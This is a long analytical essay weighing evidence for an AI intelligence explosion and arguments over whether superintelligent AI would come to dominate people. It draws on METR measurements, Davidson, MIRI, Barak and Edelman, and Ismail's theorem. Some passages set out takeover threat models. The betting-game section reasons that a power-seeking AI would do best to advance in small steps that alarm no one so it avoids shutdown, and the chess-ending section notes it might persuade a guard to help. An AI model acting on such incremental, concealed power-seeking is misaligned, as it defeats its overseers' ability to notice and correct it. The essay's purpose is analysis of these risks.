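The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not provided strong enough evidence for it. His reasons for doubt include that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow input can hold up all the others, and that physical limits eventually matter. He also argued that machines' abilities have grown much more slowly than the computing power behind them, though how much more slowly depends partly on how ability is measured. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they concede that sustained growth of the kind that leads to a singularity is a strong assumption.

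Thorstad's premise that ideas get harder to find is well supported. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But in the terms of Jones's model, β was still only about a fifth of λ, because chip density doubled about 21 times over the period they studied, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. If each doubling of density had also doubled the supply of researchers, as it might when the researchers are programs running on the chips, the supply would have grown far faster than the number needed.

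This doesn't prove that AI systems designing chips would set off an intelligence explosion, because chipmakers also need factories and experiments. Thorstad's point about slow inputs is harder to answer. If experiments take up half of a research project's time and AI makes the other half instantaneous, the project is only twice as fast, however capable the AI becomes.

### Benthall on data and hardware

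*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) makes a related case against Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If a smarter system puts in more effort and the resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall replies that the resistance may also rise. If a system that is ten times as intelligent makes ten times the effort but meets ten times the resistance, it improves no faster than before, so growth is linear, as when r is 0.

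To find out whether resistance does rise, Benthall examines one ability that almost every task needs, which is prediction. An ideal predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it in light of data, so it could improve in four ways:

| What the system improves | Benthall's limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | Nothing is more accurate than a perfect calculation |
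| Speed | The hardware sets a maximum |
| Starting probabilities | It has no intelligent way to change them without data |
| Data | No known limit, but it has to get the data from the outside world |

A system that only rewrites its own program runs out of improvements. To improve further, it needs faster hardware and better data, and if those become harder to get, its improvement slows.

The limits are real, but Benthall does not estimate how far any system is from them, and earlier examples suggest the distance can be large. A better method alone cut the time needed to plan a 20-village bus route from decades to under a second, and WeatherNext gave an extra day of warning of hurricanes without finer data. A real AI system is also far from an ideal predictor, so it can improve its starting assumptions by studying data it already has. Companies that build AI can buy chips and run experiments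 as well as rewrite programs. Benthall acknowledges that the argument is not decisive. The argument gives good reason to think self-improvement must at some point depend on the outside world, but it does not establish whether that happens before or after AI has far surpassed people.

### How fast AI is improving

Recent measurements show progress speeding up. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the time horizons of AI systems are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

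The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. However, a consistent error in those human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

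Benchmark tasks may also be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam says the gap is widening, which would mean ability at real research is growing more slowly than the extrapolated horizons.

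The Epoch Capabilities Index combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around then, developers started to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI cautions that the measured speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

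For the feedback loop with fixed hardware, what matters is how much of this progress comes from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on computing power grows 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms grows three- to sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for 45 to 58 per cent of the combined growth. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in December, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used to train its models.

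Such overestimates matter because Epoch AI separates the contributions of chips and algorithms by comparing models' capabilities with the computing used to train them. If the overestimates grew over time, outsiders have credited chips with gains that came from algorithms. The measured trend is unaffected if every estimate was too high by the same factor.

Software has improved a great deal, as a self-improvement loop requires, but companies were also adding chips during that time, and Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might never benefit from them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that these algorithms do weaken the case for such an explosion, but probably only slightly,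 given how companies are likely to measure progress. It recommends that companies publish the data that would settle the question.

### Whether the loop has started

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence about the self-improvement loop. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

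Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubled pace shows that AI speeds up AI research, but the self-improvement loop could still fade out. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links to see which ones the evidence supports.

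- More capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than it had seemed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a big increase in labour.
- More labour produces more research. Progress sped up although the supply of computing did not, which refutes the view that a shortage of computing cancels out nearly all the benefit of extra labour. The shortage could still become serious later.
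- More research makes AI more capable. This link looks only a little stronger than before.

Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but says the evidence "still could go either way". Even if each round of improvement is no faster than the last, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks society is not ready for that.

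### Why fast growth does not reveal its end

An S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it gets near its ceiling. In the simplest version, the growth rate is

growth rate = k × (1 − A / ceiling)

A system at a thousandth of the ceiling grows only 0.1 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling. If researchers can measure the growth rate only to within 10 per cent, they won't notice the ceiling until the system has reached a tenth of it. The system will reach half the ceiling only about three doubling times later. The doublings observed before the slowdown becomes detectable fit a ceiling a hundred times higher than the present level as well as one a billion times higher.

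Even a precise estimate of r would not establish whether growth has a singularity, because r can change. Ord shows that the answer depends on the whole future course of the process, which no finite stretch of data can settle. A value above 1 is therefore limited evidence for an explosion. Even the present value is hard to determine when it is close to 1. If r is 1.1, each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last, and if it is 0.9, each takes 7 per cent more. Measurements of AI progress are rarely good enough to tell these apart over a few doublings.

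The human population once followed a curve of this kind. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over most of the last million years, its percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an r of 2. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. The growth rate began to fall within about a decade, and the population on that date was a little over 8 billion.

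Measuring the causes of growth would give better evidence. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, since the shortest time a round of improvement can take limits how explosive the process can become. Results from research with a fixed supply of chips would also be more useful for estimating r than another year of rising benchmark scores.

### What forecasters expect

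In late November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two researchers who interpret the evidence differently (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks AI research alone is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

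Erdil thinks most of the disagreement is about whether AI systems can keep improving themselves on fixed hardware. A rapid explosion would require them to improve their own efficiency tenfold many times over, with the same chips and roughly the same data, before the process fizzled out. He thinks there is too little evidence so far to be confident that this would happen. Kokotajlo expects that full automation would speed up research a lot, and that AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more training data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly.

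In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, partly because it advanced so quickly in subjects where a computer can check the answers. AI research can only partly be checked this way. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers the error rate on a test, but it is much harder to score whether a line of research will produce useful results in two years.

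None of these forecasts requires growth without limit. Ten more doublings followed by a permanent plateau might be enough to make Kokotajlo right, and Erdil could be right about 2040 even if improvement then continued for centuries.

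## What the limits imply for claims that superintelligent systems will dominate

Several people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect it to leave one party in charge of everyone else. If AI becomes able to improve itself, writes the journalist Derek Thompson, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage in global power. Others fear that the AI systems themselves would take over. Both outcomes would be *domination*, meaning lasting power of one party over others, and the case for expecting either is roughly the same:

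1. AI will far exceed people in intelligence.
2. Greater intelligence will bring much better decisions.
3. Better decisions will bring greater power.
4. Greater power will bring domination.

If each of the four steps had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent. The chance of domination could be higher, because a party could also gain power without deciding better than its rivals, for example by acting faster.

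### Room above human performance

The first step, that human ability is not a natural stopping point, is the strongest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's, argues for this step in *The Problem* (2024). Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the strongest. Human brains could not easily have grown much larger, because babies have to fit through the birth canal, and a wider canal would make walking upright harder. A company that wants ten times the computing power, however, can sometimes connect ten times as many chips.

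Go is a favourable example because a program can play itself millions of times and get the result of each game immediately. In other fields, the second step may fail even if the first holds. MAI-DxO diagnosed hard cases far better than physicians did, but bots have only matched professional forecasters.

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI accept that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, and that more intelligence does not always bring more power. They deny only that AI will happen to get stuck near the human range. They say that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet people far outdo chimpanzees.

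*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, makes a similar reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that the most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, so there is no reason to suppose that the best forecaster or persuader alive has reached the limit. It compares that assumption to watching the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that light can go no faster.

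Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this misses their point. By human ability they mean what trained people can do with their tools, including AI, not what evolution gave us. The two sides are therefore partly making different comparisons. There is little reason to expect AI's abilities to stop at the level of an unaided person, but a system that tried to dominate would face people using good software.

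### Planning in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman based their case on that comparison in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people in fields such as software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it will be much better at setting strategy for a company or a country. Others can judge an engineer's work, such as a bridge design, on its own merits, but nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. The further ahead a planner looks, the less a sophisticated method improves on a simple rule of thumb, so they expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

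Some skeptics imagine two competing companies, both with AI engineers. A person with AI advisers runs one, and AI alone runs the other. The skeptics doubt that the AI-run company would have an overwhelming advantage, and think a sensible board would hesitate to follow a strategy that nobody could explain.

Barak and Edelman cite the Swedish army's tests of young men. Men who became doctors had scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament 0.7, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, which is roughly the top fifth. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, leaders would come from the top one in a thousand.

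The figures can't support such a strong conclusion. Average scores rose with the size of the company, from 0.4 for chief executives with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those with the most employees, so intelligence either helps people run large companies or helps them get the job. Boards also look for experience, contacts and charm, and few people in the top thousandth also have all three. A chief executive can make up for a middling score by hiring clever staff. The data cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what happens far above it.

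The argument about prediction is sound for plans that work only if events unfold as foreseen. But a leader can also pursue a distant goal by taking a short step, checking the result and correcting course. A controller can keep a chaotic system near a balance point in the same way, without predicting it far ahead. AI that excelled only at short-term work could be very good at this. One reader of the essay adds that an AI system would need to find only one long-range strategy that worked, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy.

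They also expected most powerful systems to have short-term goals, because it is hard to train a system on rewards that arrive only after a long series of actions. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 35 per cent of ten-step attempts succeed, but only 1 in 38,000 hundred-step attempts does. If that chance falls to 1 per cent, 37 per cent of hundred-step attempts succeed. The obstacle shrinks quickly as systems become more reliable, which fits METR's finding that time horizons are doubling every few months. However, METR's tasks are mostly software jobs and provide little evidence about strategies that take years to play out.

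Barak and Edelman's best argument doesn't depend on the points above. To dominate, an AI with long-term goals would have to be more powerful than future people who have AI tools with short-term goals, which could help them, for example, to prove that important software is secure. But this kind of partnership stopped working in chess. According to a footnote in the essay, teams of a person and an engine used to beat engines alone, though no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. A person who runs a company still supplies its aims and legal authority, but may add nothing to how well it competes. And people who can keep up only with AI's help are safe only while that AI works for them.

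### From better decisions to power

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the third step. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. The former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the world they expect as one where people and organisations stay mostly in control, and a growing share of human work consists of working with AI and controlling it.

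History supports the distinction. In *Better without AI*, Chapman objects to the usual comparison with chimpanzees, pointing out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, before they had accumulated much technology. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and inherited more knowledge.

But chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated very little knowledge, so something about human minds must have made the accumulation possible. And if power comes from pooling and passing on knowledge, as the objection holds, AI systems may gain power quickly, because they can pass on what they learn far faster than people can teach one another.

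The AI Futures Project responds to another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that nobody can properly define or measure intelligence across species. It recommends a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same kind of reasoning to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than any of us. This is a good answer to the worry about definitions, but it leaves open how much power a large lead in intelligence would bring.

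The New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* describes intelligence as only potential power, which its owner must painstakingly "cash out" in an unforgiving world. For example, a mayor with a perfect design for a storm barrier still needs money, concrete and a majority on the council. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside limits like these to hold AI back. They also say that many of the limits on AI's power *should* lie outside the system, so their view is partly a recommendation.

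How much those limits restrict AI depends on who decides to lift them. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that institutions such as hospitals adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. The adopters it worries about most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. If these groups, which have the most money and weapons, hand over decisions to AI early, caution in hospitals will do little to limit its power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that AI could have gradual effects and still not be comparable to earlier technologies.

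### When a small edge decides a contest

Limits on decision quality often leave a better reasoner with only a small advantage. Whether that is enough to win depends on how many times the contestants compete and how much they stake each time. Suppose two players start with 100 units each and bet one unit a round until one of them has none left. If the better player has a 51 per cent chance of winning each round, that player will win the whole contest about 98 per cent of the time.

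To see why, take any sequence of rounds in which the better player wins everything, and swap the winner and loser of every round. In the new sequence, the better player loses everything. The better player has exactly 100 more wins than losses in the original, so it is (0.51 / 0.49)^100, or about 55, times as likely as the swapped sequence. Every winning sequence pairs with a losing one in this way, so the odds that the better player wins the contest are about 55 to 1.

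For players who can afford to lose a and b stakes, the better player's chance is

(1 − r^a) / (1 − r^(a+b)), where r = 0.49 / 0.51

| Better player's units | Rival's units | Stake per round | Better player's chance of winning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 98% |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 51% |
| 10 | 190 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 199 | 1 | 4% |

Securities trading resembles the first row, because a firm can make thousands of small bets and a slightly better forecaster will probably come out ahead. Hacking favors a persistent attacker even more, since a failed attempt often does the attacker little harm. A coup or a decisive battle is closer to the third row. If an AI system tried to seize power and failed, its operators might shut it down before it could try again. Unless it was nearly certain to succeed, it would do better to gain ground in many small steps that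 alarmed no one.

The betting game leaves out most of what a losing side can do. A trading firm that keeps losing to a faster one can stop dealing with it, copy its methods or complain to a regulator. Countries threatened by a rising power can form an alliance. If the weaker player, once down to 50 units, has learned enough to make every later round an even bet, the better player's chance of winning everything drops from 98 to 74 per cent. The game also differs from most economic life, where both sides gain from a trade and nobody has to play until ruin.

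### Positions that skill cannot rescue

Chess has a much larger gap in skill. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the highest human rating ever at 2,882 and the best engines above 3,600. By the Elo formula, such an engine would take about 98 per cent of the points from the best human player. But if the engine has only a king against a king and a rook, an amateur who knows the standard method will normally win, because the engine has no move that avoids the loss, however far ahead it calculates.

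An AI system with no money, no network connection and nobody willing to act for it is like a chess player in a lost ending. Its intelligence would help only if it found a way to change its situation, such as persuading a guard to help. Real situations are less hopeless than a lost chess ending because no set of rules lists every possible move. People also tend to let AI systems spend money and use the internet because this makes them more useful assistants.

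Much greater skill can make up for a poor start in tasks where such an advantage is possible. In the betting game, a player who starts with 10 of the 200 units wins 33 per cent of contests with a 51 per cent chance of winning each round, but 98 per cent with a 60 per cent chance. If luck limits even the most skilled player to 51 per cent, an opponent who starts with the other 190 units usually wins.

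### Speed, copies and coordination

An AI system could also pull ahead by deciding faster, even if each decision were no better than a person's. In the earlier example of two companies with AI engineers, the engineers might need an hour to build and test each idea, after which the chief executive decides what to try next. If the human chief executive takes eight hours to decide and the AI one takes a minute, the AI-led company tests almost nine ideas for every one its rival tests. The human could keep up by letting AI make those decisions too, but would then be in charge mostly in name.

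Speed also matters in the betting game, where the contest with stakes of one unit lasts about 4,800 rounds on average. That takes 13 years at one round a day and 80 minutes at one round a second. Rivals who need weeks to agree on a response would have time to do so only in the slower contest. Some rounds can't go any faster, though, because a factory takes time to build and voters can choose a new council only at an election.

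If a program judged storms exactly as well as our mayor does, copies of it could advise a thousand towns at once, and its owner would have influence in all of them. The forum post *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* complains that people confuse this kind of advantage with a new form of thought, one that could do things we couldn't do even with unlimited time. The distinction is fair, but a system could dominate without a new form of thought, just as a large, fast army can defeat an enemy whose soldiers are equally clever.

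Genewein and colleagues set a bar for superintelligence based mostly on this kind of collective strength. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, and people allowed any tool could "match" a superintelligence by first building one.

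They also estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. One party could then run an enormous number of copies of an AI, and so could its rivals. Cheap copies give AI users a great advantage over people without AI, but they let a single party dominate only if it also has better models or far more chips than everyone else.

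Copies can also pool what they learn, and systems of the same design can exchange the numerical adjustments that training produces. But Genewein and colleagues caution that a system may not be able to learn to act well only from a record of what another system saw and did.

Identical copies of a system may also work together more easily than a committee of people who each have a career to protect, but the copies all have the same blind spots. The amateur who beat a program built on KataGo could have used the same strategy against every copy. Copies also don't automatically have the same aims, since two companies can give the same model opposite instructions.

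### Ismail's theorem

The economist Mehmet Ismail tried to prove that, under certain conditions, no AI could be superhuman at everything. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, considers games in which two players take turns and can see every earlier move. They play each game in both roles, so that neither benefits from going first. To count as superhuman, an AI must outscore a rational person at some game, never score lower than that person at any game, and never play worse than average in the judgement of human experts. Ismail makes three assumptions about the person:

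- **Access:** the person can read the AI's code and so knows its strategy.
- **Rationality:** the person picks whatever strategy earns the most against it.
- **Freedom of the mind:** the AI cannot predict the person's choices, for example by simulating their brain.

The proof uses the *centipede game*, in which players take turns to either stop the game or continue. In a version with ten turns, whoever stops on turn 1 gets 2, and the other player gets 0. Each time someone continues, both amounts rise by 1, so stopping on turn 7 earns 8 and leaves the other player 6. If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 and the second gets 10.

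The player on turn 10 does better by stopping. Knowing this, the player on turn 9 should stop first, and the same reasoning leads back to turn 1. In experiments, though, people usually continue for a while and earn much more. An AI would therefore not be superhuman at this game whether it stopped immediately or later. If it stopped immediately, it would do worse than the average person. If it planned to stop later, say on turn 8, a person who had read its code could stop on turn 7 and get 8 while the AI got 6.

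The proof has a gap, at least for this version of the game, because the AI can choose at random. Suppose it moves second, stops on turn 8 with probability 0.6 and otherwise never stops. The person could take 8 on turn 7, but continuing earns an average of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 12 = 9. The AI then averages 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4. If the AI moves first, stops on turn 7 with probability 0.6 and otherwise never stops, it averages 8.4 and the person 8. In both roles, the person earns the highest average possible but still less than the AI. The AI has this advantage only if the person can't learn its random choices in advance by reading its code.

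Even a flawless proof would have little bearing on claims of domination, because its assumptions exclude most real conflicts. Companies keep their code secret, and reading the billions of numbers in a neural network doesn't reveal its plans. No one could work out the best reply to a strong chess program's whole strategy, let alone to a plan for winning a war. Real conflicts also involve hidden information and more than two parties. Ismail acknowledges that an AI may be superhuman if any of the three assumptions fails, and recommends making AI research widely accessible and barring AI from access to human brains.

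The definition of "superhuman" is also very strict. A system could take over without meeting it, for example if it outperformed people at everything except the centipede game.

### From power to domination

Superior ability doesn't by itself lead to domination. Chess engines are far stronger than any person, yet people still run the tournaments and collect the prize money. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) treats professional chess as a model for other fields and argues that engines have reshaped its power structures as well as its play. Any such shift in power happened without the engines trying to take control.

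Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models also wouldn't try to dominate. Living things care about survival and resources because natural selection eliminated those that didn't. A language model's goals come from its users, and it has learned human values along with human knowledge, so it would never generate a plan to turn people into paperclips as a plausible answer to a request for paperclips.

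The usual reply is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent system would seek them whatever its goal. Heylighen answers that no system could compute how to "eliminate all obstacles", because the list of obstacles is endless. It would include hurricanes, rust and termites, and replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would create more rust.

This shows that nobody can remove every obstacle in the best possible way, but ambitious people and companies don't try to. They acquire money and allies because these help against obstacles they haven't thought of yet. As with bus routes, a good approximate plan can be easy to find even when the perfect one is too hard to find.

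Heylighen's argument about motives is more persuasive for a system that only imitates text than for one that developers have also trained by rewarding success. MIRI expects superintelligent systems to pursue goals persistently, and to have the wrong ones. Heylighen concedes that AI agents able to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours, and might compete with people for electricity. Some users will also want power, and a system that takes its goals from its users could help them get it. Heylighen's argument does not rule out a government asking an obedient system to help it dominate its neighbours.

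A party could dominate without reaching the limits of intelligence if it had a large enough lead over its rivals and used it before they caught up. The forum post *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that smarter, better organised newcomers usually reshape a place to suit themselves, in ways that the earlier inhabitants can't undo. Vietnam and Afghanistan are important exceptions. The United States had far better weapons and military intelligence than its opponents in both wars and won most of the battles, but left without lasting control of either country. Occupiers usually depend on local people to keep a country running, and those people can refuse. A party with enough capable machines might not need their cooperation.

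The size of a lead depends partly on how fast AI is improving. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rival six months behind has less than a third of the leader's horizon. If they doubled once a year, the rival would have about 70 per cent of it. The leader also needs time to turn the lead into a lasting advantage. In the betting game, six months at one round a day allows about 180 rounds, in which a player with a 51 per cent chance gains fewer than four units on average. At one round a minute, six months allows more than 260,000 rounds, and the contest would almost certainly end within the first week or two.
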